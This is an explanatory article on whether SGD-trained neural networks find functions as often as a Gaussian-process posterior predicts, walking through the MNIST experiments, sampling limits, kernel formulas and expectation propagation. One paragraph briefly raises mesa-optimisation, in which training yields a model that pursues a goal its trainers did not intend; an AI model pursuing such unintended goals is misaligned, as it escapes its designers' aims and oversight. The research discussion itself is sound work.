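# Do SGD-trained networks find functions as often as a Gaussian-process posterior predicts? The experiments and their critics

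## What is being compared, and what would a match show?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs agree with a set of labelled examples, the training set S. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights, measures the error on a small random batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that error, and repeats with the next batch. Deep networks are typically overparameterised, meaning that they have many more weights than training examples. An overparameterised network can represent an enormous number of functions that fit S perfectly but give different outputs for inputs outside S.

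Almost all functions that fit the training set S predict badly on new data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, to tell odd digits from even ones, then looked at the labels the networks gave to a test set E of 100 further images. There are $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images odd or even, and every one is compatible with a perfect score on S. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about one in $10^{25}$ gets three or fewer wrong. Picking a labelling at random would do about as well as flipping a coin for each image. The SGD-trained networks got fewer than two of the 100 wrong on average.

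Classical learning theory does not predict this. Its usual guarantees tie the expected error to some measure of the size of the whole class of functions a model can express, and for deep networks that class is so large that the guarantees are too weak to be useful. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that real networks can in practice reach functions in this class that generalize badly. They put random labels on the photographs in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, and networks still reached zero training error with only a moderate increase in computation. Mingard and colleagues take this experiment as their starting point.

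So something must favour the good functions over the bad ones when both fit the data equally well. Any such preference is called an inductive bias. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a plain-language companion to the MNIST study, illustrates it with curve fitting. A polynomial with 51 coefficients, fitted to a handful of points from a sine-like curve, predicts poorly between and beyond them. A network with more than 10,000 weights, fitted to the same points, gives a simple curve fairly close to the true one, even though it can fit a more complicated curve when extra points are added to force one.

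Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that the polynomial also generalises well if one adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term. Given points on a straight line, it then returns a straight line, however many higher-order terms it has available. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can express everything but ranks the solutions that fit. That seems right, and it explains how a very flexible model can generalise. But nobody wrote such a penalty into the MNIST networks, so we still need to explain where their ranking comes from.

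### Two places the preference could sit

One possible source of good generalisation is the optimiser, and a large literature studies how SGD favours some solutions over others. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, gradient descent converges on the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In deep networks, many studies link good generalisation to flat minima, regions where the error barely rises when the weights change slightly, and some suggest that SGD tends to end up there.

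The other candidate is the map from a network's weights to the function it computes, which is in place before training starts. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew attention to this map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many weight settings give the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. If the functions with the most settings also predict well, almost any search that fits the data will tend to find a good one.

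Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how unevenly random weights are distributed across functions, using a network small enough for some functions to recur in a random sample. The network had seven binary inputs and one binary output, so there were $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, none would have appeared twice. Instead, the frequencies followed a law under which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude rarer. The frequent functions were simple, meaning that their outputs can be described briefly. The researchers also noted that networks generalise under many optimisers, including some that use no gradients, and that replacing SGD with plain gradient descent changes test performance by a few per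 cent at most.

A recent theorem suggests that the map from weights to functions can be enough to explain generalisation, at least under favourable conditions. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. Suppose a small network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, can reproduce the rule behind the labels. Then the error of a large network chosen this way, of width $W$ and depth $D$, falls roughly as $wdWD/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The large network has about $W^2D$ weights, so for small $w$ and $d$ it can generalise from far fewer examples than it has weights. This is because the small network fits inside the large one in an exponential number of ways, so its function occupies a large volume of weight space. The proof doesn't involve an optimiser, so the theorem leaves open whether networks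 trained in practice generalise for this reason.

The answer matters to researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. A system in use will meet situations that its training data did not cover, and its behaviour there depends on which of the many functions that fit the data it has learned. Some alignment researchers also worry about mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one its trainers intended. How likely this is depends largely on inductive bias. Researchers can hope to learn about that bias from architectures and random weights if most of it comes from the map, but they have to follow the training process itself if it comes from the optimiser.

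### Prior, posterior and optimiser probability

To compare the candidates one needs to put numbers on them. Start with an untrained network. Draw its weights $\theta$ at random from a fixed distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and call the resulting function $\mathcal{M}(\theta)$. The prior probability of a function $f$ is the chance that this procedure yields $f$:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

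The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the weights give $f$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution of the weights. $P(f)$ is therefore the share of weight space that gives $f$, with more probable weights counting for more.

Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels it gives to the images in S and E, and ignore what it does elsewhere. Among networks that fit S perfectly, two functions differ only if they label some image in E differently, so a string of 100 zeros and ones identifies each function. This definition doesn't use the correct labels of E. Using E sorts networks into a finite number of bins so that repeats can be counted, since otherwise no function would ever appear twice.

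Next come the data. The experiments use a 0-1 likelihood: $P(S|f)$ is 1 if $f$ labels every training example correctly and 0 if it gets even one wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \quad \text{for any } f \text{ that fits } S,$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Since $P(S)$ is the same for each of them, the data strike out the functions that fail and leave the proportions among the survivors exactly as they were. In principle one could sample from this posterior by drawing random weights again and again, throwing away every network that makes a mistake on S, and recording the rest.

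The optimiser probability $P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)$ is the chance that a network trained from random initial weights computes the function $f$ when it first classifies all of S correctly. It is defined by training networks to fit S rather than by discarding those that don't. When the optimiser is SGD, it is written $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$. It measures the size of the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to $f$.

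Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of weight space fits S and that this 1% contains just three functions, A, B and C. The last two columns give two possible results of 1,000 training runs.

| Function | Share of weight space | Posterior probability | Runs, if SGD matches | Runs, if SGD does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80% | 80% | 790 | 310 |
| B | 0.15% | 15% | 160 | 640 |
| C | 0.05% | 5% | 50 | 50 |

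The definitions allow either result. Nearly every run begins in the 99% of weight space that does not fit S, and its path from there depends on the shape of the error surface. B might occupy very little of weight space, and SGD might still reach it from a wide range of starting points. The companion post acknowledges that although it may seem likely that SGD finds high-posterior functions more often, this is not self-evident and has to be checked.

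### Why a Gaussian process can stand in for random sampling

A random network almost never labels 10,000 digits correctly, so checking by brute force with the throwing-away procedure would take impractically long. The experiments instead use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions where the function's values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions. A Gaussian process is fully specified by a mean value for each input and a kernel, a rule that gives how strongly the function's values at any two inputs vary together.

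The link to neural networks goes back to Neal (1994), who observed that a distribution over weights matters only through the distribution over functions it implies. In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the output for a given image is a sum of independent and identically distributed contributions, one from each hidden unit. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of units grows, provided the variance of the weights shrinks in proportion (otherwise the sum grows without bound). Because the same units respond to every image, the outputs for two images are correlated, to a degree that depends on how similarly the units respond to them. By the multidimensional version of the theorem, these outputs also become jointly Gaussian.

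Deeper networks are harder to analyze because, at any finite width, the second hidden layer receives inputs that are only approximately Gaussian. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoided this problem by taking the layers to infinite width one at a time. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence when all the layers grow together, which is closer to how real networks are widened. They also compared Gaussian processes with finite random networks conditioned on data, using a slow but reliable sampling method, and found close agreement on five of six datasets. The networks and datasets had to be small for this comparison.

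If the prior is a Gaussian process and the labels are treated as numbers to predict, conditioning on the training data takes only matrix algebra. There is also some reason to expect a Gaussian process to behave like a trained network, because Wilson shows one that fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably, much as the networks in Zhang's experiment did.

Lee and colleagues had already found that the accuracy of networks trained by gradient methods approaches that of the Gaussian process as the networks widen. Matthews and colleagues thought this suggested that SGD mimics Bayesian inference, and hoped for follow-up work. Comparing $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$ with $P_B(f|S)$ function by function is a much more demanding test than comparing accuracy, because two learners can each get two images in 100 wrong but not the same two.

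### Reading a match or a mismatch

Mingard and colleagues set out in advance what each result would mean. If the two probabilities differ significantly, SGD is an important source of inductive bias. If they are broadly similar across many architectures, datasets and optimisers, the main source is the prior of the untrained network. They reported a strong correlation and drew the second conclusion. In effect, they argue that if random draws from the weights that fit S produce the same functions at about the same rates as SGD, then SGD's particular properties cannot have been necessary to find those functions.

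A match would not by itself explain good generalisation. In the made-up case, A could mislabel half of E, and SGD and random sampling would then both find a bad function four times in five. A full explanation would also have to show that the posterior concentrates on accurate functions, which Mingard and colleagues examined separately, and ideally why the map gives those functions such large shares.

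A match would also not show how SGD arrives at its proportions. SGD and the prior might favour simple functions for different reasons, and the counts would still correlate. The counts are also coarse, because two networks that agree on the 100 images in E are counted as the same function even if they disagree on other images. A discrepancy that looks small on a plot covering several orders of magnitude may still shift the average error by about one per cent, which is small compared with the gap between a trained network and random guessing but can matter a good deal in practice.

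A mismatch is harder to interpret than the stated logic suggests. The Gaussian-process posterior describes an infinitely wide version of the network that SGD trained, so a disagreement could come from the optimiser, the difference in width, or approximations in the Gaussian-process calculation.

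## How is a function's frequency estimated from trained networks?

The optimiser probability is an average over everything that varies from one training run to the next. In compact form, it is

$$P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S) = \int p(\theta_0)\, \Pr(f \mid \theta_0, S)\, d\theta_0$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the initial weights and $p$ for the distribution they come from. The second factor is the chance that training on S from $\theta_0$ ends at the function $f$. It can lie between 0 and 1 because SGD picks its batches at random, so the same starting weights can lead to different functions.

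Nobody can evaluate this integral directly for a realistic network, but sampling from it is simple, if expensive: train a network, see which function comes out, and start again. Mingard and colleagues set the procedure out as Algorithm 1 of their paper. They choose a network, an optimiser, a loss, a training set S and a test set E, and keep all of these fixed. Then they go through the following steps:

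1. Draw fresh initial weights at random.
2. Train on S until the first epoch (one full pass through S) at which the network classifies every example in S correctly.
3. Run the trained network on the inputs in E and record its labels as a string of zeros and ones.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are $n$ strings. If a string $f$ has turned up $\rho_f$ times, estimate its probability as $\rho_f/n$.

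In the main MNIST experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and SGD uses batches of 32 images and a learning rate of 0.01. The initial weights come from a truncated Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{w}$ for a layer of width $w$, or about 0.03 for 1,024 units.

The network outputs a single real number for each image, and step 3 labels the image 1 (odd) if that number is positive and 0 (even) otherwise. With MSE loss, the training targets are −1 and 1 so that the threshold, zero, is halfway between them.

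All the datasets have two classes, in some cases because the original classes were merged. Fashion-MNIST, for example, is a collection of small pictures of clothing. Its T-shirts, coats, pullovers, shirts and bags became class 0, and its trousers, dresses and footwear became class 1. Merging keeps the space of functions smaller, since 100 images with ten possible labels each would allow $10^{100}$ strings of labels instead of about $10^{30}$. It also makes the task coarser, because a network that sorts digits into odd and even doesn't have to distinguish a 3 from a 5.

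Because the training set S stays fixed, the frequencies describe what the optimiser does with that set alone. Valle Pérez and colleagues had used an earlier form of the method on a small network with seven binary inputs, and they averaged the frequencies over different training sets. Mingard and colleagues mention such averaging as possible future work.

### When a run stops, and which runs count

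The stopping rule in step 2 depends on training accuracy, not loss. Training with MSE stops as soon as every training output has the right sign, even if some outputs are 0.1 where the target is 1. Further training would still change the weights and could flip the label of a test image whose output is close to zero. The rule may therefore stop training well before the network converges.

To see whether this matters, Mingard and colleagues ran some experiments with what they call overtraining, where training continues after the network first fits S and stops only after a set number of epochs with zero training error (64 in the experiments they report). On MNIST, overtraining changed the frequencies less than switching to another optimiser did.

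Other researchers use a different stopping rule. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), they train every network for 60 epochs, with batches of two examples, and keep only the networks with zero training error. A network that fits the data in epoch 5 therefore trains for 55 more epochs, while one that fits in epoch 58 trains for two more. As a result, "the functions SGD finds" means something slightly different in the two studies.

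Some runs never reach 100% accuracy within the maximum number of iterations. Mingard and colleagues discard these runs so that the frequencies of the remaining functions add up to one. The estimate is therefore the probability of ending at $f$ given that training succeeds. Discarding failed runs matters little if failures are rare or equally likely for all functions. But if networks heading towards certain functions get stuck more often than others, those functions will look rarer than expected from the size of their basins of attraction.

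In the earlier study, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that plain SGD often could not fit the rules they wanted their small network to learn, even after many thousands of iterations. They switched to a variant that keeps a running score of how badly the network does on each training example and puts the worst ones into the next batch more often. The variant almost always succeeded, but the resulting frequencies are for the variant rather than plain SGD.

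### What a million runs can resolve

A simplified calculation shows which functions this procedure can measure. In the main experiment the SGD-trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of E on average. Suppose that every one of the 100 images has the same 1.88% chance of being misread, independently of the others. A network then gets all 100 right with probability $0.9812^{100} \approx 0.15$. A particular function with $k$ errors, meaning one that gets a specified set of $k$ images wrong and all the others right, has probability

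$$0.0188^{k} \times 0.9812^{100-k}$$

Each additional error makes a given function about 52 times rarer, but there are also many more functions to choose from.

| Images wrong | Number of such functions | Probability of each | Expected count of each in $10^6$ runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 150,000 | 15% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.29% | 2,900 | 29% |
| 2 | 4,950 | $5.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 55 | 27% |
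| 3 | 161,700 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | 17% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.02 | 8% |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | $3.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.0004 | 3% |

A million runs would produce about 29,000 networks with five errors. But there are 75 million different functions with five errors, and any given one turns up only about four times in $10^{10}$ runs, so a million runs cannot measure its probability. They also can't measure the probabilities of individual functions with three or four errors. In total, about 29% of the runs end at functions whose individual probabilities the experiment can't estimate.

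Assuming equal chances overstates the problem. In the real experiment, some images are much harder than others, so the runs are concentrated on fewer functions.

If a rare function does recur, appearing $k$ times, chance alone moves that count by about $\sqrt{k}$, a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. This is 13% for a function seen 55 times and 32% for one seen 10 times. For a count of 10, a 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 5 to 18. That range is wide for estimating the probability itself, but it matters much less on a logarithmic plot covering several powers of ten, which is how Mingard and colleagues present their comparisons.

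Below that, the estimation errors are no longer symmetrical. For example, among the table's functions with four errors, nearly all of those that appear in a million runs appear exactly once. Their estimated probability is therefore one in a million, about fifty times their true probability. Including the millions of equally probable functions that never appeared would correct the average, but they aren't on the plot.

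Valle Pérez and colleagues show the same effect for random weights. The smallest probability one can estimate from $N$ samples is $1/N$, and in each of their samples of $10^6$, $10^7$ and $10^8$ networks, the rarest functions seem more probable than they are. For random weights and for their variant of SGD, they usually left out of their plots any function seen only once.

Mingard and colleagues use a stricter cut-off of ten. They place any function with a lower count on an axis of the plot, along with functions that one of the two samples missed completely. A dot on an axis may therefore represent a function that a method found as many as nine times, rather than one it never found. The plot for an experiment with partly randomised training labels is an exception and shows the low counts as well. The networks behind the dots on the axes still count towards the average error.

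With a cut-off of ten, the smallest probability that a plot can show in its proper place is $10/n$ for $n$ runs. This is one in 100,000 for a million runs and one in 1,000 for ten thousand. Mingard and colleagues typically trained between $10^4$ and $10^6$ networks per experiment, and up to $10^7$ for some systems. They trained far fewer where training was slow, with 2,000 runs for one convolutional network (designed for images) and 2,200 for one recurrent network that reads text. With 2,000 runs, a function must appear in at least 0.5% of them to reach the cut-off.

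### Why E has only 50 or 100 inputs

Adding images to the test set E splits each function into more specific ones, since two networks that give the same labels on the old images may give different labels on a new one. If the errors are independent, a function's probability on a doubled test set is the product of its probabilities on the two halves. A function with probability one in 1,000 on each half has probability one in a million on the whole set, so seeing it ten times takes about ten million training runs, instead of ten thousand for either half alone.

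According to Mingard and colleagues, doubling E generally requires roughly squaring the number of runs to get results of similar quality. Doubling E in the main experiment would therefore take $10^{12}$ trained networks instead of a million. On the equal-chances assumption, a network would label all 10,000 images in MNIST's standard test set correctly about once in $10^{82}$ runs. For larger test sets, Mingard and colleagues suggest estimating the highest probabilities indirectly, by multiplying those measured on small sets. This works only to the extent that errors on different images are independent.

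A very small E would take little compute but would not be very informative. Ten images allow only 1,024 possible functions, and on the same assumption 83% of all runs would end at the correct one, leaving little to compare.

The right size for E also depends on how hard the task is. In one experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained recurrent networks to sort IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. They trained only ten thousand networks because each took so long, and these networks misjudged 4.28% of the test reviews. If every review were equally likely to be misjudged, a particular function with one mistake would appear about 50 times with 50 reviews in E, but only about six times with 100, which is below the cut-off. They used 50. They also increased the size of S to 45,000 and removed the most common words from the reviews so that some functions would recur often enough to count.

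The method fails on harder problems. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured an error of 32% for convolutional networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. If every image is again equally likely to be misclassified, the correct labelling of 100 test images would turn up about twice in $10^{17}$ runs. Unequal chances would make it more frequent, but the increase would have to be enormous for the method to work.

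One can therefore count functions only on tasks that the networks already do well. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that small errors are easier to study this way, and that the optimiser's own bias may be larger on tasks with larger errors. If so, the choice of tasks makes agreement more likely, and a match on MNIST is weaker evidence about harder problems than one might infer from the number of runs.

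### What the bit string leaves out

The main experiment leaves 59,900 of MNIST's 70,000 images unexamined. If errors were independent and equally likely on every image, two networks that both classified all of E correctly would disagree on roughly 2,200 of those images, the same number as two networks chosen without regard to E. Real networks probably disagree less, since they tend to misclassify the same difficult digits. Even so, each bin of networks with the same string contains a vast number of different functions.

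Mingard and colleagues defend this as a coarse-graining of the functions on the full input space, meaning that they group together functions that differ only in details they do not track. They also point out that one can choose the set of inputs on which to define a function, such as every possible image or only those in some dataset. To check that their results did not depend on the particular set of 100 images, they repeated an experiment with a second set that shared no images with the first, and got broadly similar results.

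I think the defence holds for explaining test accuracy, since E comes from the same source as the images normally used to measure it.

Matching bin counts are weaker evidence about whole functions. If SGD finds each fine-grained function as often as random sampling does, the two methods must also fill each bin equally often, but the reverse does not follow. Within the bin of networks that label E perfectly, those trained by SGD could treat upside-down digits one way and randomly sampled networks could treat them another, and the counts would still match. If the counts for a bin differ, however, the two methods must also differ in how often they find at least some of the functions inside it.

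Coarse-graining is unnecessary when the input space is tiny. Mingard and colleagues ran a separate check on the network with seven binary inputs, which has only 128 possible inputs. They defined a function as the full list of its 128 outputs, so two networks with the same list compute exactly the same function. They trained on 32 of the inputs, which leaves $2^{96}$ functions that fit. To get enough repeats of the same function, they had to choose target rules that random weights produce fairly often, so even this check covers only rules that are simple compared with most of the $2^{128}$ possibilities.

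## How is the Gaussian process probability of the same function computed?

One of the two probabilities in the comparison comes from counting trained networks. Mingard and colleagues calculate the other, $P_B(f|S)$, without training. They take the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), which approximates a random network, and condition it on the labels of S. Before conditioning, the process has mean zero for every input because a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the architecture affects the process only through its kernel.

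### The kernel

The kernel of a fully connected network builds up layer by layer. Write an image $x$ as a list of $d$ pixel values. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up and adds a constant called a bias. Suppose that the weights into a layer with $n$ inputs are independent with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and that the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. For two images $x$ and $x'$, the sums that a unit in the first hidden layer computes then have covariance

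$$K^{0}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{d}$$

The unit then applies the ReLU function, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. To find the covariance one layer up, we need the average product of two such outputs when the sums are jointly Gaussian. This average has an exact formula:

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{K^{l-1}(x,x)\,K^{l-1}(x',x')}\;\big[\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big]$$

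$$\theta = \arccos\frac{K^{l-1}(x,x')}{\sqrt{K^{l-1}(x,x)\,K^{l-1}(x',x')}}$$

The MNIST network has two hidden layers, so the kernel of its output is $K^2$. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the same formula, known as the arccosine kernel, and credit it to Cho and Saul (2009).

For example, if two images have no lit pixel in common and we ignore the biases, their sums in the first hidden layer have correlation 0. Applying the formula once raises the correlation to 0.32, and applying it again raises it to 0.49. A random network therefore gives the two images the same label about two times in three. A pair that starts with correlation 0.5 ends at 0.68 after the same two applications.

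The labels don't appear in these formulas. For this reason, *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes the NNGP as label-agnostic, meaning that it represents the data the same way whatever the network has to learn.

For convolutional networks, the kernel also depends on which patches of the two images each unit receives. Valle Pérez and colleagues computed this kernel with code by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) uses the exact formula for fully connected networks and, for more complex ones, a Monte Carlo estimate that goes back to Novak and colleagues. This method initialises a network at random $M$ times, runs it on all the images each time, and averages the product of the outputs for every pair of images. With 10,000 independent outputs, the typical sampling error in an estimated variance would be about 1.4%.

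The Monte Carlo estimate works for any architecture that one can initialise and run, including the LSTM, a recurrent network that Mingard and colleagues trained on film reviews. Greg Yang proved in 2019 that wide recurrent networks also become Gaussian processes, so there is a limiting kernel to estimate. Helias and colleagues derive the limit for a simpler kind of recurrent network. For their own kernels, Mingard and colleagues build on work by Garriga-Alonso's and Novak's groups.

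One experiment trained a convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, but used the kernel of the same network without batch normalisation for the comparison. The kernel therefore does not quite match the trained network.

### The prior

We still have to choose $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$. Mingard and colleagues used the distribution from which SGD starts as the prior for the weights. For fully connected layers this means $\sigma_w = 1$, once we divide out the width of the layer as above. The biases are an exception, because SGD starts them all at zero but the prior gives them a small spread, typically $\sigma_b = 0.1\,\sigma_w$. This seems reasonable, since training moves the biases away from zero and a prior without biases would rule out the networks that SGD produces. But it means that the two sides of the comparison differ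 slightly before any data are used.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had chosen the variances more freely, which they call a limitation. On their small network with seven binary inputs, the Gaussian process matched the trained networks well when $\sigma_w = \sigma_b = 10$ but much less well when both were 1. Tying the prior to the initialisation removes most of this freedom, so a good match is harder to get by tuning.

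### Treating labels as numbers

The second half of the calculation conditions the Gaussian process on the training labels. How to do this depends on the loss, the quantity that training makes small. Mingard and colleagues trained some networks with mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the outputs and the targets −1 and 1. On the Gaussian-process side they accordingly treat each of the $m$ training labels $y_i$ as a noisy measurement of the function's value at $x_i$:

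$$P(S|f) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-m/2}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2\Big)$$

Mingard and colleagues omit the minus sign before the squared error in both the preprint and the journal version. This must be a misprint, because without the minus sign a function would be more likely the further its outputs were from the labels.

They set the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to 0.002, to imitate a network that SGD has trained to a small loss. The standard deviation is then about 0.045, so the Gaussian process must pass very close to −1 or 1 at every training image. The trained networks' outputs can be further from these values, because training stops as soon as every training image's output has the correct sign. The posterior therefore resembles a network trained for longer than most of those in the sample.

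With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior is also Gaussian. Let $K_{SS}$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training images, $K_{ES}$ the matrix between test and training images, and so on. The outputs on E then have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mu = K_{ES}\,(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

$$\Sigma = K_{EE} - K_{ES}\,(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{SE}$$

In the main experiment, $K_{SS}$ is a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix, but $\mu$ has only 100 entries and $\Sigma$ is 100-by-100. Mingard and colleagues draw 100 outputs at a time from this distribution, threshold them at zero and count how often each resulting string occurs, as they do for trained networks.

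A draw takes almost no compute compared with training a network, so the experiments could usually use between $10^5$ and $10^7$ draws. The estimate has the same kind of sampling error as the optimiser's frequencies, and the same cut-off of ten applies.

They concede that this is not fully Bayesian, because it treats the training labels as noisy numbers and the test labels as signs. They expect the difference to be small.

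### Treating labels as signs

Most classifiers are trained with a different loss, cross-entropy (CE), which penalises a network more the less probability it assigns to the correct label. CE training was also faster in these experiments, so Mingard and colleagues used it for many of them. For the corresponding posterior, they return to the 0-1 likelihood, which requires only that every training label be correct. They argue that this likelihood best describes an optimiser that trains with CE and stops when it reaches zero training error. The posterior they call "CE" therefore usually doesn't use cross-entropy. For the LSTM, the calculation was numerically unstable with the 0-1 likelihood, so they used a smoothed version closer to true cross-entropy.

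Under the 0-1 likelihood, $P(S)$ is the probability that 10,000 jointly Gaussian outputs all have the right signs. This is the share of a 10,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution that lies in one orthant, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant. Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011) report in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* that exact geometric solutions exist only up to five dimensions.

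Mingard and colleagues instead use expectation propagation (EP), an approximation that replaces awkward constraints with Gaussian ones. Each training example imposes a hard constraint, a step function that equals 1 if the output has the right sign and 0 if it doesn't. EP replaces every step with a bell-shaped factor, which can be multiplied with the prior exactly. It adjusts these factors one at a time, as Cunningham and colleagues set out:

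1. Start from the prior, with all the replacement factors flat, so that they have no effect yet.
2. Pick a training example and divide its current factor out of the approximation. What remains, the "cavity", is the distribution of that example's output given everything else.
3. Multiply the cavity by the true step function. This cuts off the side of the bell curve with the wrong sign. Compute the total mass, mean and variance of what is left, which takes only one-dimensional formulas.
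4. Choose a new Gaussian factor that gives the same mass, mean and variance when it multiplies the cavity.
5. Put the new factor into the approximation and move on to the next example. Keep cycling through the examples until nothing changes.
6. The total mass of the final approximation is the estimate of $P(S)$.

In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, EP usually settled in fewer than ten passes through the constraints.

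The same method gives the probability of any labelling of any set of inputs. To find the posterior probability of a function $f$, Mingard and colleagues run EP once on the 10,000 training labels and once on those labels together with the 100 labels that $f$ gives to E. They then divide:

$$P_B(f|S) \approx \frac{P_{EP}(f)}{P_{EP}(S)}$$

They call this the ratio of likelihoods. They found that instead drawing samples from EP's approximate posterior and counting, as with MSE, gives very similar answers for the more probable functions.

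The ratio gives a probability even for a function that never turns up in a sample. Mingard and colleagues could therefore calculate a probability for a labelling with 50 mistakes on 100 images, which no feasible number of draws would produce. In the CE comparisons, however, they evaluated only the functions that the optimiser had found, so a function that has high posterior probability but that training never reaches would not appear on those plots.

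### One example by both routes

In an example with one training point, labelled +1, and one test point, let the kernel be 1 between each point and itself and 0.9 between the two points. Only two functions fit the training label, one labelling the test point +1 and the other −1.

With MSE, the formulas above give a posterior mean of $0.9/1.002 = 0.898$ and a variance of $1 - 0.81/1.002 = 0.192$ at the test point. The mean is 2.05 standard deviations above zero, so the probability of + is 0.98.

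With the 0-1 likelihood, the training output only has to be positive, which has prior probability one half. To find the chance that both outputs are positive, stretch the plane until the correlated bell curve becomes round. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the quadrant then becomes a wedge, and the probability is the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. For a correlation of 0.9 the angle is about 154 degrees, so the probability is 0.428. Dividing by one half gives

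$$P_B(+|S) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.9)}{\pi} \approx 0.86$$

EP estimates the same quantity. With a single constraint, it gets $P(S) = 0.5$ exactly. With two constraints, we repeat the steps above until the factors stop changing. This gives 0.415 for two positive outputs, a little below the true 0.428, and 0.072 for one positive and one negative output, which is almost exactly right. Dividing both by 0.5 gives the third row of this table.

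| Method | Test point + | Test point − | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE posterior | 0.980 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0-1 posterior, exact | 0.856 | 0.144 | 1 |
| 0-1 posterior, EP ratio | 0.831 | 0.144 | 0.975 |
| The same, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.852 | 0.148 | 1 |

The MSE and 0-1 posteriors use the same prior and the same training label, but they give the test point a minus label with different probabilities, 2% for MSE and 14% for 0-1, because they condition on different events. MSE requires the training output to be close to 1. The 0-1 likelihood allows any positive value, and under the prior 38% of the positive values are below 0.5. If the training output is only 0.1, the test output is positive with probability 0.58. The 0-1 posterior's probability of a positive test output, 0.86, is an average over all positive training outputs.

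The two posteriors also respond differently to the scale of the kernel. If we multiply every kernel value by 4 and leave the targets at ±1, the MSE probability of + drops from 0.98 to 0.85, close to the 0-1 probability of 0.86. If we multiply by 100 instead, it drops to 0.58, and if we multiply by a quarter, it rises above 0.9999. The 0-1 probability stays the same in every case, because multiplying a function by a positive constant doesn't change its signs.

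The scale of the weights and inputs matters in these experiments. With $\sigma_w = 1$ and small biases, each ReLU layer roughly halves the variance, so a two-layer network's output has about a quarter of the variance of its first-layer sums. Mingard and colleagues also typically scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 for MSE but left them between 0 and 255 for CE. Multiplying the pixels by 255 would multiply the first-layer variance by about 65,000. This would change the MSE posterior completely, but its only effect on the 0-1 posterior would be to make the biases negligible.

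The scale matters again when the step function is smoothed. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a smooth S-shaped curve, the probit, in their EP calculations, which amounts to adding noise of variance 1 to every output before taking its sign. In the example, this lowers the probability of + from 0.86 to 0.65. Multiplying the kernel by 100 makes the noise almost negligible and brings the probability back up to 0.85. This may partly explain why their match was better with the larger variances. Mingard and colleagues compared the step with the probit on 100 randomly chosen MNIST functions and found that the logarithms of the probabilities differed by 0.013% on average and 0.58% at most.

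### Correcting EP's estimates

In the small example, EP's probabilities for the two functions add up to 0.975 instead of 1. The shortfall was much larger in the real experiments. Mingard and colleagues corrected it by multiplying all the EP estimates for a system by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities of the functions the optimiser had found summed to 1.

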